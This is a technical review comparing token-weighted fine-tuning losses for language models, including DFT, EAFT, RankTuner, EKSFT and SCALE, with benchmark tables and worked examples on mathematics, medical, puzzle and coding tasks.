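SFT sometimes made models worse on harder problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell from 6.7% to 2.5% on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong school students, while DFT raised it to 8.6%. DFT stayed ahead at all four learning rates that Wu and colleagues tried, so a badly tuned baseline is unlikely to explain the gap. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B went from 62.2% to 54.9% with SFT and to 67.7% with DFT. On mathematics problems with images, DFT's advantage over SFT was two points or less.

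Wu and colleagues also found that DFT lowered accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions from real users. SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT reduced it to 30.1%. They concluded that DFT reinforces answers to which a model already assigns high probability, and that ordinary SFT is more reliable for teaching facts.

### Does the derivation show that SFT is defective?

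A reward of 1/p is large when p is small, but the model receives it only a fraction p of the time. If p is 0.01, 100 samples contain one match on average, with a reward of 100, so the average reward is 1. The average is 1 for any p because the derivation multiplies and divides by p.

The large reward would matter if the model were trained by sampling, since most updates would be zero and a few would be huge. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes this problem as unbounded variance. SFT instead takes the answer from the dataset and makes the average update directly, with a push on the target's logit that never exceeds 1. *Aligning LLMs with Biomedical Knowledge using Balanced Fine-Tuning* (2025) also distinguishes the unbounded reward from the bounded gradient. *InfoSFT* (2026) describes SFT as giving every sample a weight of 1, and DFT as giving each sample a weight equal to its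 probability.

The identity shows that DFT is equivalent to reinforcement learning one token at a time, with a reward of 1 for matching the example. *One-Token Rollout* (2025) uses this kind of reinforcement learning, sampling several candidates for each token. When wrong candidates carry no penalty, it is equivalent to DFT, up to sampling error. The reward is unusual because a correct step in different words earns nothing, whereas in reinforcement learning for mathematics, any solution that reaches the right answer usually earns the reward. *How Fast Should a Model Commit to Supervision?* (2026) applies the power family to the probability P of reaching the correct answer by any line of reasoning, which matters more than the probability of each token. Its losses range from 1 − P to −ln P.

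Token weights depart from the derivation, which begins with whole answers and so calls for weighting each answer by the probability of its full text. If each token in a 300-token answer has a probability of 0.9, the full text has a probability of about 2 × 10^−14. Wu and colleagues switched to token weights for numerical stability. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, whole-answer weights gave an accuracy of 15.8%, no better than before training. Using the geometric mean of the token probabilities gave 17.2%, and token weights gave 31.6%.

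*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* makes a better theoretical case for DFT by proving that its objective is a tighter lower bound than SFT's on the reinforcement learning objective, so improving it gives a stronger guarantee about the reward. The paper also finds that the bound loosens as the model drifts from its starting distribution. The weights also change with every update, creating a feedback loop that *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* (2026) analyzes step by step.

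### Mathematics, medicine and puzzles

Li and colleagues suspected that the benefit depends on how much the starting model already knows. They ranked three tasks by the starting models' mean target probability, which was about 0.8 for NuminaMath, between 0.50 and 0.59 for medical reasoning, and between 0.01 and 0.07 for puzzles built on typed lettering ("figfont" puzzles). They then trained several models on each task for one pass through the data.

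On mathematics, −p clearly beat NLL for every model, and so did NLL with a threshold of 0.2.

| Model | Before training (%) | NLL (%) | NLL where p ≥ 0.2 (%) | −p (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.91 | 6.49 | 10.33 | 10.56 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.49 | 11.10 | 18.65 | 19.11 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 14.97 | 17.00 | 32.04 | 32.75 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.23 | 22.67 | 38.16 | 36.51 |

The threshold loss drops tokens with probability below 0.2 and leaves the NLL update unchanged for those above it. Dropping the unlikely tokens was enough to produce nearly all of the gain, and for the largest Qwen model it did better than −p, so the smooth shape of the weight seems to matter little.

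In medicine, the two losses gave average scores within about two points of each other for all four models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, averaged 33.56% with NLL and 33.83% with −p. Differences on single tests were sometimes larger. With Llama-3.1-8B, −p scored almost 13 points higher than NLL on one set of medical questions and 10 points lower on another.

On the puzzles the order reversed, with NLL ahead of −p. Qwen2.5-7B solved 35.20% of them exactly after training with NLL and none after training with −p. Its score on a softer measure, which gives partial credit for similar spelling, rose from 45% before training to 82% with NLL but fell to 10% with −p. The other three models solved about 1% with NLL and none with −p.

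Wang and colleagues later repeated the three comparisons. The mathematics gap was almost the same, at 23.46% against 35.84% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the medical scores were again close. They did not reproduce the most striking puzzle result. Qwen2.5-7B trained with NLL solved only 0.78% of the puzzles, though it still earned more partial credit than with −p, at 40% against 27%. The direction of the puzzle result seems reliable, but its size depends on details of the training run.

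Other tasks mostly fit the pattern. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model specialized in code, and its average score on programming tests rose from 63.6% to 74.7% with NLL and to 77.8% with −p. For seven languages with little text online, including Telugu, Yoruba and Zulu, NLL raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on a general knowledge and reasoning test from 7.1% to 16.1%, while −p raised it to only 11.5%. Wang and colleagues trained a small model on a mixture of general and reasoning data. It scored higher on mathematics with −p (13.1% against 9.7%) and higher on general tasks with NLL (34.8% against 33.4%).

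### What the model gains in mathematics

One explanation for the mathematics results is that −p filters out bad training tokens. Li and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by training only on tokens within certain ranges of probability under the starting model. Training only on low-probability tokens gave poor results with every loss, and the least probable tenth of tokens accounted for most of the damage from training on all tokens with NLL.

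Training on only the most likely tenth of the tokens raised accuracy to roughly 33–34% with all three losses, about twice what NLL achieved on the full dataset. The third loss, ln(1 − p), has a push equal to p, so it favours likely tokens even more. The starting model already gave 81% of the tokens in this dataset a probability above 0.55, so it must have been close to certain about the top tenth. Training on those tokens probably made it commit more firmly to things it could already do, rather than teaching it new mathematics.

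A loss that sharpens the model's predictions could raise its test score considerably without improving its reasoning, because both teams generated mathematics answers at temperature 1. At that setting, each token is drawn at random according to the model's probabilities. If each token in a 300-token solution has a 0.5% risk of being a fatal error, 22% of solutions will avoid one. If the risk is 0.1%, 74% will.

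The medical and puzzle tests used temperature 0, which always picks the most likely token, so sharpening helps much less there. The comparison across the three domains therefore mixes the effect of prior knowledge with the effect of how the models produced their answers. Testing the mathematics models at temperature 0 would help separate the two.

Another experiment by Wu and colleagues suggests that the benefit goes beyond avoiding wrong labels. They had Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B answer 100,000 questions four times each, kept the roughly 140,000 correct answers, and trained the model on them. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 24.0% and DFT reached 35.4%, while GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, reached 32.0%. Wrong final answers cannot explain the gap between ordinary fine-tuning and DFT, though some of the correct answers may have contained bad steps.

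Faster learning also explains part of −p's advantage over NLL, and most of it for Llama-3.1-8B. When Wang and colleagues trained this model on mathematics for three passes instead of one, NLL rose from 6.5% after the first pass to 10.4% after the third, while −p rose from 10.0% to 10.8%.

None of this shows directly that −p protects what a model knew before. Wang and colleagues came closest, by testing Llama-3.1-8B on medical questions after training it on mathematics. It scored 44.1% with −p and 43.1% with NLL. Both scores are nearly double the 22.8% it scored before training, probably because it had learned to give answers in the expected form, so the test is a poor measure of forgetting.

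A model that does best after fine-tuning may also be a poor starting point for later training. In *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on logic puzzles with many of these losses, then applied the same reinforcement learning to each, which changed the rankings substantially. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, NLL restricted to likely tokens gave the best score before reinforcement learning and the worst after it, below ordinary SFT. The researchers attribute such reversals to the gap between the training examples and the answers the model itself generates during reinforcement learning.

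### Varying the exponent and the model's size

Li and colleagues tried values of a from 0.1 to 10. In mathematics, accuracy rose until a was about 1 and then stayed fairly level. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 17.00% with NLL, 32.75% at a = 1 and 31.50% at a = 10, even though a = 10 almost ignores tokens with a probability below 0.5. On the puzzles, the best value was 0.1, the lowest they tried, and performance fell quickly as a approached 1.

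Training on mathematics raised the mean target probability from 0.80 to 0.83 with NLL and to 0.87 with −p, as expected, because −p directly maximises this average. On the puzzles, however, it rose from 0.07 to 0.65 with NLL and only to 0.32 with −p. Therefore −p does worse on unfamiliar material at least partly because it makes slow progress, as MAE did when image classifiers started from scratch.

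Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on about 140,000 general instructions, to vary prior knowledge while keeping the task the same. They then compared the −p and NLL versions on AlpacaEval2, an automated test that judges pairs of answers. After an adjustment for answer length, the −p version won 41.0% of the time with 3 billion parameters, 49.6% with 7 billion and 57.5% with 14 billion. Their account predicts this shift, but the largest model was also trained with a fiftieth of the smallest model's learning rate and a quarter of its batch size. On mathematics, the advantage of −p grew steadily from 3 billion to 32 billion parameters, again with lower learning rates for the larger models.

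### The theorem and its dependence on wrong labels

Li and colleagues support their account with a theorem that compares how fast −p and NLL raise the probability of the true answer at the first instant of training. For a weak prior, the theorem assumes that the model gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. For a strong prior, it assumes that the probabilities of the true answer and the training label add up to at least 0.55 in at least 70% of cases. It also assumes that each prompt has exactly one true answer, and it simplifies the network so that the logits respond evenly to training. Under these conditions, −p raises the probability of the true answer faster than NLL when the prior is strong and more slowly when it is weak.

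The strong-prior result also requires the share of wrong labels to exceed some minimum. To see why, suppose there are two possible answers and the model gives the true one a probability of 0.9. The table shows how fast each kind of label changes that probability, per unit of learning rate.

| Label | NLL | −p |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.018 | +0.016 |
| Wrong | −0.162 | −0.016 |

If every label is correct, NLL is slightly faster, because weighting by p can only slow down learning from a correct label, however strong the prior. The advantage of −p comes entirely from the wrong labels, where it avoids nine tenths of the damage. In this example, −p makes faster progress than NLL once about 1.2% of labels are wrong. When 10% are wrong, NLL makes no net progress, while −p still does. If the model instead gives the true answer a probability of 0.1, a correct label raises that probability ten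 times as fast under NLL as under −p.

The weak-prior half of the theorem is less informative. If every token has the same probability, every token also gets the same weight, so −p makes the same updates as NLL would at a much lower learning rate. Raising the learning rate for −p would remove the difference, at least at the start. The theorem also covers only the first instant of training, so it does not establish which loss produces the better final model.

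An experiment on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, supports the idea that label quality matters separately from prior knowledge. Li and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models on the original labels and on a version with some labels changed. Both models scored above 80% before training.

| Model | Labels | NLL (%) | −p (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | Original | 95.0 | 93.4 |
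| Qwen2.5-14B | Some changed | 27.0 | 91.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 91.0 | 86.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Some changed | 27.2 | 85.0 |

Each model had the same prior knowledge for both versions, so prior strength cannot explain why the better loss changed. Li and colleagues still class the clean version as a weak-prior task and the noisy one as a strong-prior task, although their ranking of tasks by prior strength doesn't measure label noise. The collapse under NLL is also suspiciously large. They describe the changes to the labels as small, yet a score of 27% is close to guessing among four options. If a small share of labels were wrong at random, the correct answer would still be the most common label for similar questions, and a model would normally do far better than chance. The experiment is therefore good evidence that wrong labels can reverse which loss does better, but a poor guide to how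 much they usually matter.

### What the average probability can tell a developer

Li and colleagues suggest measuring the mean target probability before training and choosing the loss accordingly. This takes little compute, since it needs only one run of the starting model over a sample of the data. The measurement is most useful when the mean is close to zero. On the puzzles, where it was, −p failed with every model.

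A high average means that the training text is easy for the model to predict, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the model can do the task. Llama-3.1-8B gave the tokens of the mathematics solutions an average probability of about 0.8, yet it solved fewer than 1% of the test problems before training. A model predicting a token in a worked solution is given all the correct steps so far, and much of what follows is routine algebra or repetition. It has to produce those steps itself when it solves a problem alone.

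The average also doesn't show how the probabilities are spread. The 100 tokens in the earlier example, most of them at 0.95 and a few at 0.05, average 0.815. If all 100 had a probability of 0.815, −p would multiply every update by the same number, and the choice between −p and NLL would hardly matter.

Even within mathematics, models with similar averages can gain very different amounts. All four models that Li and colleagues trained on NuminaMath started at about 0.8, yet −p beat NLL by anywhere from 4 points for Llama-3.1-8B to almost 16 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The gain also depends on the dataset. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Wu and colleagues found DFT 13.6 points ahead of SFT on NuminaMath and nine points ahead on OpenR1, a mathematics dataset with longer reasoning. They used a version of OpenR1 from which other researchers had removed the solutions that an automatic checker marked as wrong.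 Cleaner labels may explain the smaller gap, but the OpenR1 run also made three passes through the data, which may have let SFT catch up.

Li and colleagues caution that predicted probability can diverge from real ability when a model is miscalibrated or confidently makes things up. Averaging makes this hard to notice. Suppose a 20-token answer names Canberra as Australia's capital, and the starting model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.01 because it favours Sydney, but gives each of the other 19 tokens 0.95. The average is 0.90, which looks like a strong prior and would lead a developer to choose −p. With that loss, the push on "Canberra" is 0.0099, about a fifth of the push on each of the other tokens. Under NLL it is 0.99, about 20 times theirs. The developer would be much more likely to catch the error by looking at the least likely tokens individually and checking some of them against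 a reliable source.

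## Using entropy to separate uncertainty from disagreement

Large datasets contain too many unlikely tokens to check by hand, but entropy allows an automatic first sort. It separates the tokens where the model strongly favours a different option from those where it spreads probability over many plausible options. Researchers disagree about how to train on these tokens. One method weakens training on tokens that contradict the model's confident predictions, another strengthens it, and a third instead drops the tokens where the model is uncertain.

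### Two kinds of unlikely target

In one context, a model gives one token a probability of 0.98 and the target 0.02. In another, it gives 0.05 to each of 20 tokens, including the target.

Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning (EAFT), the method that Diao and colleagues propose for confident conflicts, multiplies NLL by an entropy weight:

loss = −(H₂₀ / ln 20) ln p

H₂₀ is the entropy over the model's 20 most likely tokens. Its maximum is ln 20, about 3.0, so the weight lies between 0 and 1. Using only 20 tokens saves memory, and the result has a correlation of 0.999 with the exact entropy.

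The entropy in the first context is 0.98 × 0.020 + 0.02 × 3.91, or 0.098, which gives a weight of 0.033. In the second it is ln 20, which gives a weight of 1.

| Objective | Weight, strong favourite | Push | Weight, even spread | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | 1 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.95 |
| DFT (weight p) | 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.05 | 0.048 |
| EAFT | 0.033 | 0.032 | 1 | 0.95 |

DFT suppresses both updates, while EAFT suppresses only the first. EAFT therefore keeps the full update for a new fact that the model is uncertain about.

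DFT does not amplify the gradients on confident conflicts, although Diao and colleagues argue that weights based on probability alone risk doing so. DFT's weight never exceeds 1, and in this example it cuts the conflict's push slightly more than EAFT does. The appendix to Diao and colleagues' paper itself describes DFT as dampening the gradients of low-probability targets. DFT also doesn't raise the conflict's share of the training signal. If the model gives a routine token 0.9 and a single alternative the other 0.1, the routine token's push is 0.09 under DFT and 0.011 under EAFT. The conflict's push is therefore about a fifth of the routine token's under DFT and three times the routine token's under EAFT. The fairer criticism of DFT is that it also suppresses the uncertain tokens.

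These figures treat the entropy weight as a fixed number during each update. Li and colleagues note in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* that the published formula doesn't specify whether the weight is fixed. If it isn't, the model can also lower this loss by lowering its entropy. In the first context, this effect would push the target's logit down by about 0.10, three times as much as the weighted NLL pushes it up, and the model would give even more probability to the token it already favours.

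### How much EAFT preserves, and at what cost

EAFT came from a pilot experiment on the causes of forgetting. Diao and colleagues excluded from the loss every token in the bottom 15% for both entropy and probability, and the usual decline in general ability almost disappeared. They concluded that these tokens are the main cause of forgetting. The pilot suggests that training on them contributes to forgetting, but it had no comparison run that excluded the same number of other low-probability tokens, so it can't show that their low entropy is the reason.

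For the main experiments, they fine-tuned three models on 19,000 mathematics problems. They also ran smaller tests on medical reasoning and tool use (calling external software functions). They measured general ability with MMLU (broad knowledge), IFEval (following instructions) and CLUEWSC (pronoun resolution in Chinese). Each cell in the table gives the average score on the trained task, then the average on the general tests.

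| Model and training data | Before training | SFT | DFT | EAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, mathematics | 68.3 / 81.1 | 69.4 / 76.5 | 63.5 / 78.1 | 69.3 / 80.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, mathematics | 43.8 / 84.8 | 66.5 / 81.6 | 55.3 / 80.7 | 65.5 / 83.7 |
| GLM4-9B, mathematics | 34.5 / 76.6 | 40.1 / 70.6 | 36.4 / 68.2 | 39.4 / 72.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, medical | 72.6 / 86.1 | 73.6 / 81.3 | not tested | 73.7 / 84.5 |
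| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, tool use | 60.5 / 81.1 | 61.4 / 74.8 | not tested | 60.8 / 77.5 |

General ability fell less with EAFT than with SFT in every row. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct trained on mathematics, the general average fell by 4.6 points with SFT, 3.0 with DFT and 1.0 with EAFT. Most of the SFT decline came from the Chinese pronoun test, where the score dropped from 85.2 to 74.5. The MMLU score fell by only 0.6 points, so little of the ability that EAFT preserved here was factual knowledge.

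The evidence that EAFT teaches the new task as well as SFT comes mainly from the 32-billion-parameter model, where SFT added 22.7 points in mathematics and EAFT added 21.7. The 4-billion-parameter models had little room to improve. On tool use, SFT added 0.9 points and EAFT added 0.3. Diao and colleagues chose which checkpoint to report by its average score on these same benchmarks, which inflates every method's results.

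The DFT results are hard to reconcile with the idea that confident conflicts cause most forgetting. DFT gives these conflicts very little weight, yet general ability fell further with DFT than with SFT on two of the three models. This may be because DFT concentrates training on tokens the model already finds likely, whereas EAFT gives most of those little weight too. Some of EAFT's protection against forgetting may come from giving confident predictions little weight whether or not the label agrees with them.

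DFT also did worse than SFT in mathematics on all three models, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct ended almost five points below where it started. *Beyond Log Likelihood* would predict the opposite for a model this strong in mathematics. The high quality of the labels probably explains the result. A much larger Qwen model wrote the training answers, and Diao and colleagues kept only the correct ones. With few wrong labels to filter out, a weight of p mostly slows learning.

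Two other studies trained the same starting model, Qwen3-8B, on different mathematics data and ranked SFT and DFT in opposite orders. *Probability-Entropy Calibration* (Yu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used 10,000 NuminaMath solutions. Averaged over five benchmarks, SFT lowered accuracy from 33.1% to 25.1%, while DFT raised it to 38.6%. *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used 3,000 reasoning traces from a version of OpenR1 with wrong answers removed. On its four benchmarks, SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 39.1%, and DFT only to 36.2%. The benchmarks and training settings also differed, but a strong starting model was clearly not enough to make DFT the better choice.

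Diao and colleagues also tested a version of EAFT that drops the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy, whatever their probability. Qwen3-4B-Instruct then scored 65.60 in mathematics, compared with 69.27 for EAFT and 68.3 before training. The dropped tokens therefore carried useful signal, and EAFT keeps some of it because even a weight of 0.03 has an effect over ten passes through the data. The exact shape of the gate seems less important. Squaring or cubing the entropy weight, or replacing it with a steep S-shaped curve, also preserved more general ability than SFT did.

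### Correcting confident mistakes harder

EAFT makes sense if the model's confident predictions are usually better than the labels that contradict them. Diao and colleagues found that these conflicts in the mathematics data largely involved specific names such as "Jayden", rare terms and noise, in answers they had already verified as correct. Most of the conflicts were therefore probably not about facts, and the model's top prediction and the label could often both have been acceptable. The experiments show that keeping a model's own wording can help, but they provide little evidence about conflicts in which either the prediction or the label is false. Diao and colleagues accept that the gate would also protect a confident but false prediction.

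Yu and colleagues take the opposite view. If a model confidently predicts "5" as the final answer and the correct one is "6", they want a strong correction. If it gives similar probabilities to "essentially" and "basically", the choice hardly matters, so they want a weak one. This approach assumes that the label is right when the model confidently disagrees with it, and that it is only one of several good options when the model is uncertain.

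Their method, RankTuner, compares two ranks. The target's actual rank R is its position when the model's candidates are sorted from most to least likely. The expected rank E is the average position of a token drawn from the model's own probabilities. In the example with a strong favourite, R is 2 and E is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 2, or 1.02. With 20 equally likely tokens, E is 10.5. The relative rank indicator is

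I = 2^(f(R) − f(E)), where f(x) = 1/log₂(x + 1)

It falls below 1 when the target ranks worse than expected, and its inverse serves as the training weight. In practice, RankTuner approximates this weight from the target probability and the entropy:

weight = (p × s)^(−K), where K = 1/(log₂(ξ + 1))²

Here s is a lower bound on the expected rank, and ξ is the larger of s and R. When the entropy H is below 2 bits, s is 2 minus the model's highest probability. Above that, s is 2^H/4 + 1, with H in bits. For the strong favourite, s is 1.02 and K is 0.40, which gives a weight of 4.7. For the even spread, s is 6 and K is 0.05, which gives a weight of about 1.1. The exact indicator would give the first case a weight of 1.3, so most of the extra emphasis on confident mistakes comes from the approximation.

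In the mathematics experiments, Yu and colleagues multiplied this weight by p, reasoning that most unlikely tokens in mathematics are noise. This makes the weights in the two contexts 0.094 and 0.053. The extra factor keeps the weight from ever exceeding 1, so a confident mistake always gets less weight than under plain SFT, although more than under DFT. The mathematics results therefore can't show whether such mistakes should get extra weight.

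RankTuner still did well there. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 37.3% over the five benchmarks with RankTuner, compared with 23.4% for SFT, 24.0% for EAFT and 34.6% for DFT. But TALR, an earlier method that uses a power of p and ignores entropy, reached 37.5%. RankTuner had a clearer advantage in variety, with the model solving 63.3% of problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 59.9% for TALR and 53.8% for DFT.

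In one control, K is always 1, so the two factors of p cancel and the weight becomes 1/s. This favours tokens where the model is confident, the reverse of EAFT. The average score was 23.7%, almost the same as for SFT and EAFT. Weighting by entropy alone changed the score by only about half a point in either direction on this data, which suggests that the large gains came from the probability weight.

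The programming experiments test the central idea better because they left out the extra factor of p. In these experiments, giving confident mistakes extra weight did no visible harm compared with SFT, but it helped little. On HumanEval, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 62.7% with RankTuner, 62.0% with SFT and 59.4% with EAFT. The test has only 164 problems, so the gap between RankTuner and SFT is about one problem. The 3-billion-parameter version scored 51.3% before fine-tuning, and every kind of fine-tuning lowered its score, to 41.8% with RankTuner and 40.9% with SFT.

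Yu and colleagues also found a weakness of entropy weights. They inserted an irrelevant sentence into 100 of 1,000 mathematics solutions, then ranked all the tokens by several scores. The top tenth by entropy contained 55% of the inserted tokens, compared with 26% for RankTuner's score. A model is often unsure how an irrelevant sentence will continue, so EAFT would give much of this noise a high weight. Ranking by −ln p put 40% of the inserted tokens in the top tenth, but this isn't a weakness of DFT, which gives the least weight to the tokens with the highest −ln p.

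### Leaving out the uncertain tokens

Liu and colleagues treat the two contexts in almost the opposite way to EAFT. Their method, EKSFT, stops training the model to imitate the label at the 20% of tokens where the model's entropy is highest and the 20% where it has moved furthest from its starting version. This movement is measured by KL divergence, a standard way to quantify the difference between two probability distributions. The two groups overlap and together cover about 27% of tokens. At those positions, one extra loss term rewards higher entropy and another pulls the model back towards its starting probabilities.

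A target that competes with a strong favourite therefore keeps its full NLL gradient, unless the model has already drifted far at that point. If the target is one of 20 equally likely tokens, it gets no NLL gradient. This makes sense if the label deserves trust where the model is confident, and if no single label should crowd out the alternatives where the model is uncertain. Liu and colleagues want to keep those alternatives because they use SFT as a short preparation for reinforcement learning, which works better when the model produces varied solutions.

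They justify the choice partly by arguing that uncertain tokens dominate the SFT gradient, but their calculation compares these tokens only with ones that the model predicts confidently and correctly. The gradient across all the logits has a magnitude of 0.97 for the even spread and 1.39 for the strong favourite, so Diao and colleagues are right that a confident conflict produces the larger gradient per token. Which kind of token dominates a whole training run also depends on how many there are of each.

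The results after reinforcement learning favour EKSFT. Liu and colleagues gave every model the same further training on 43,000 problems and measured average accuracy on four mathematics competitions.

| Model | No SFT first | SFT first | DFT first | EKSFT first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 43.4 | 45.8 | 39.1 | 47.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.6 | 48.3 | 39.9 | 51.1 |

DFT was worse than skipping SFT. It raises the probability of answers the model already favours, which may leave reinforcement learning with fewer alternatives to try.

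The benefit of masking uncertain tokens is less clear without the two extra loss terms. Before reinforcement learning, masking alone gave Qwen3-4B an average of 39.4%, below the 41.0% from ordinary SFT. For Qwen3-8B it gave 41.3%, above SFT's 39.1%. The extra terms without masking gave 39.2% and 40.5%, respectively. The full method reached 41.7% and 43.1%, so the parts seem to work better together than separately.

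Liu and colleagues also masked a random 10% of tokens, and accuracy on the 2024 AIME was 35.0%, compared with 46.3% for SFT. That loss is surprisingly large for so few tokens, and the entropy term is a likely cause, since in this run it also rewarded uncertainty where the model should be sure, such as in the digits of a calculation. *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that a similar entropy term harmed performance on knowledge-heavy tasks much less when it applied only to the 20% most uncertain tokens. In that study, low-entropy tokens were often nouns and numbers, while high-entropy tokens were often connectors such as "wait" and "alternatively".

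EAFT, RankTuner and EKSFT have conflicting designs, but their evidence conflicts less because each team measured something different. EAFT preserved general ability, RankTuner improved mathematics scores on NuminaMath, and EKSFT prepared models for reinforcement learning. When the model confidently disagreed with a label, none of the teams separated the cases where the label was right from those where it was wrong. That comparison would show when each approach is justified.

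### Reversing an update after training

The weights in EAFT and RankTuner are never negative, so they can't reverse the push towards a disputed label. Li and colleagues designed SCALE to make reversal possible. It begins with ordinary SFT, using LoRA, which leaves the original weights W unchanged and learns a small matrix ΔW to add to them in each part of the network. SCALE then freezes both and trains a gate λ that controls how strongly the learned change applies. For an input h, the output becomes

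Wh + λΔWh

When the gate λ is 1, the result is the ordinary fine-tuned model, and when it is 0, the change from fine-tuning has no effect. Values between 0 and 1 weaken the change, values above 1 strengthen it, and negative values reverse it. The gate's value can differ between tokens and between parts of the network.

Li and colleagues trained the gates on 20,000 examples only to lower the entropy of the model's next-token predictions, making them more certain, with no reward for matching the next token in the example. A preliminary test on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gave some support for this approach. Turning off the learned change wherever it had raised entropy increased average mathematics accuracy from 15.5% to 22.6%, while turning it off wherever it had lowered entropy reduced accuracy to 12.6%.

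A model with two possible answers shows when the approach should work. Let m be the correct answer's logit minus the wrong answer's, so that the correct answer has probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−m)). Suppose one part of the learned change adds λa to m. The entropy then changes with λ at the rate

dH/dλ = −m p(1 − p)a

If the correct answer is ahead, m is positive, so lowering the entropy strengthens helpful changes (positive a) and weakens harmful ones. If it is behind, m is negative and the effect reverses. At m = 0 there is no signal.

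Suppose the answers are Canberra and Sydney, and a helpful change has a = 0.5. If "Canberra" has a probability of 0.70 at λ = 1, raising λ to 3 lifts it to 0.86. If "Canberra" starts at 0.30, minimising entropy lowers λ instead, and at λ = −1 the probability falls to 0.14. Entropy falls from 0.61 to 0.40 in both cases, so the training objective improves by the same amount whether the model moves towards the right answer or the wrong one. Li and colleagues prove a more general result, that small gate updates improve performance as long as lower entropy and better answers mostly go together in the directions the gates can move. They did not measure whether this condition held in their experiments.

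SCALE had the highest average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks for all three models.

| Model | Before training (%) | SFT with LoRA (%) | EAFT (%) | DFT (%) | SCALE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 10.2 | 15.5 | 14.4 | 32.8 | 37.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 10.0 | 21.9 | 22.7 | 37.5 | 43.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 22.0 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 34.7 | 36.6 |

These scores are somewhat optimistic, because Li and colleagues tried 42 ranges for the gate and reported the one that scored best on the test benchmarks. With the range fixed at −6 to 3, three runs on the smallest model averaged 37.8%, against 32.3% for DFT. The result is therefore stable, but that range was the best one from the earlier search.

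Reversal helped a lot in mathematics. When Li and colleagues replaced negative gate values with zero, accuracy fell from 37.1% to 20.1% on the smallest model and from 42.5% to 33.4% on the 7-billion-parameter one. Reversal hurt one model in programming, where the same replacement raised its HumanEval score from 49.8% to 52.6%.

Training the gates on the labels with NLL gave only 16.2% on the smallest model, so the gain comes from lowering entropy, not from the extra parameters. Some of the gain may come from sharper sampling, as with DFT, since these mathematics scores also average 16 sampled answers per problem.

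Results on tests of other abilities were mixed. On BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 64.5% with SCALE and 49.1% with ordinary LoRA training. On the science questions in OpenBookQA, SCALE did worse than ordinary LoRA training for all three models, and the 7-billion-parameter model scored 30.8% instead of 35.4%. The two-answer model would predict such a loss, because the three models got only about a third of the questions right and usually ranked a wrong answer above the correct one. But scores rose slightly on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, where two of the three models were also wrong more often than right. A cleaner test would divide the questions by whether the fine-tuned model already ranked the correct answer first, and measure the effect of the gates on each group.

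## Confidence from the frozen starting model or from the model in training

DFT and EAFT recompute each token's weight from the model as it trains. A developer can instead compute every weight once, from the frozen starting model, and keep it for the whole run. This choice greatly affects how varied the trained model's answers are, and it also affects how long a confident error persists.

### How a moving weight reinforces itself

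DFT weights each token by its current probability, so likely tokens get larger weights. The update makes these tokens likelier, which raises their weights for the next update.

As an example, two target tokens appear in separate contexts, each with a single alternative. The starting model gives one target a probability of 0.30 and the other 0.05. If each context appears once per step, training moves the logits directly with a learning rate of 2, and the contexts don't affect each other, the gap between a target's logit and its alternative's grows by 4w(1 − p) per step, where w is the weight and p is the target's current probability.

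| Step | DFT, likelier target | DFT, less likely target | Ratio of DFT weights | Frozen weights, likelier target | Frozen weights, less likely target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.050 | 6.0 | 0.30 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.060 | 8.3 | 0.50 | 0.060 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.074 | 9.9 | 0.64 | 0.071 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.095 | 9.0 | 0.74 | 0.085 |

The ratio of the DFT weights climbs from 6 to about 10, then starts to fall because the more likely token's probability is approaching 1 and has little left to gain. With frozen weights, the ratio stays at 6.

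The less likely target still rises in both cases. It can fall only if other updates push it down, which can happen because contexts share parameters. Suppose every change to the likelier target's logit gap moves the less likely target's gap half as far in the opposite direction. In the first step, the less likely target's gap gains 0.19 from its own example and loses 0.42 from the other, so its probability drops to 0.04 and its DFT weight also drops. Under NLL, the gap would gain 3.8 and lose 1.4, so the target would still rise.

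### Where the loop ends

*Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* proves what DFT converges to in a single context. Let d(v) be the share of the training data in which token v comes next. If the weights are fixed at the current probabilities for one step, the distribution that minimises the loss is proportional to d(v) times the current probability. The next step multiplies by d(v) again, so after k steps

pₖ(v) ∝ p₀(v) d(v)ᵏ

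where p₀ is the starting model's probability. As k grows, the most common token in the data ends up with all the probability. The proof requires that one token be strictly the most common, that the starting model give it some probability, and that every step reach its optimum. With frozen weights, the factor d(v) enters only once, and the optimum is proportional to d(v)p₀(v).

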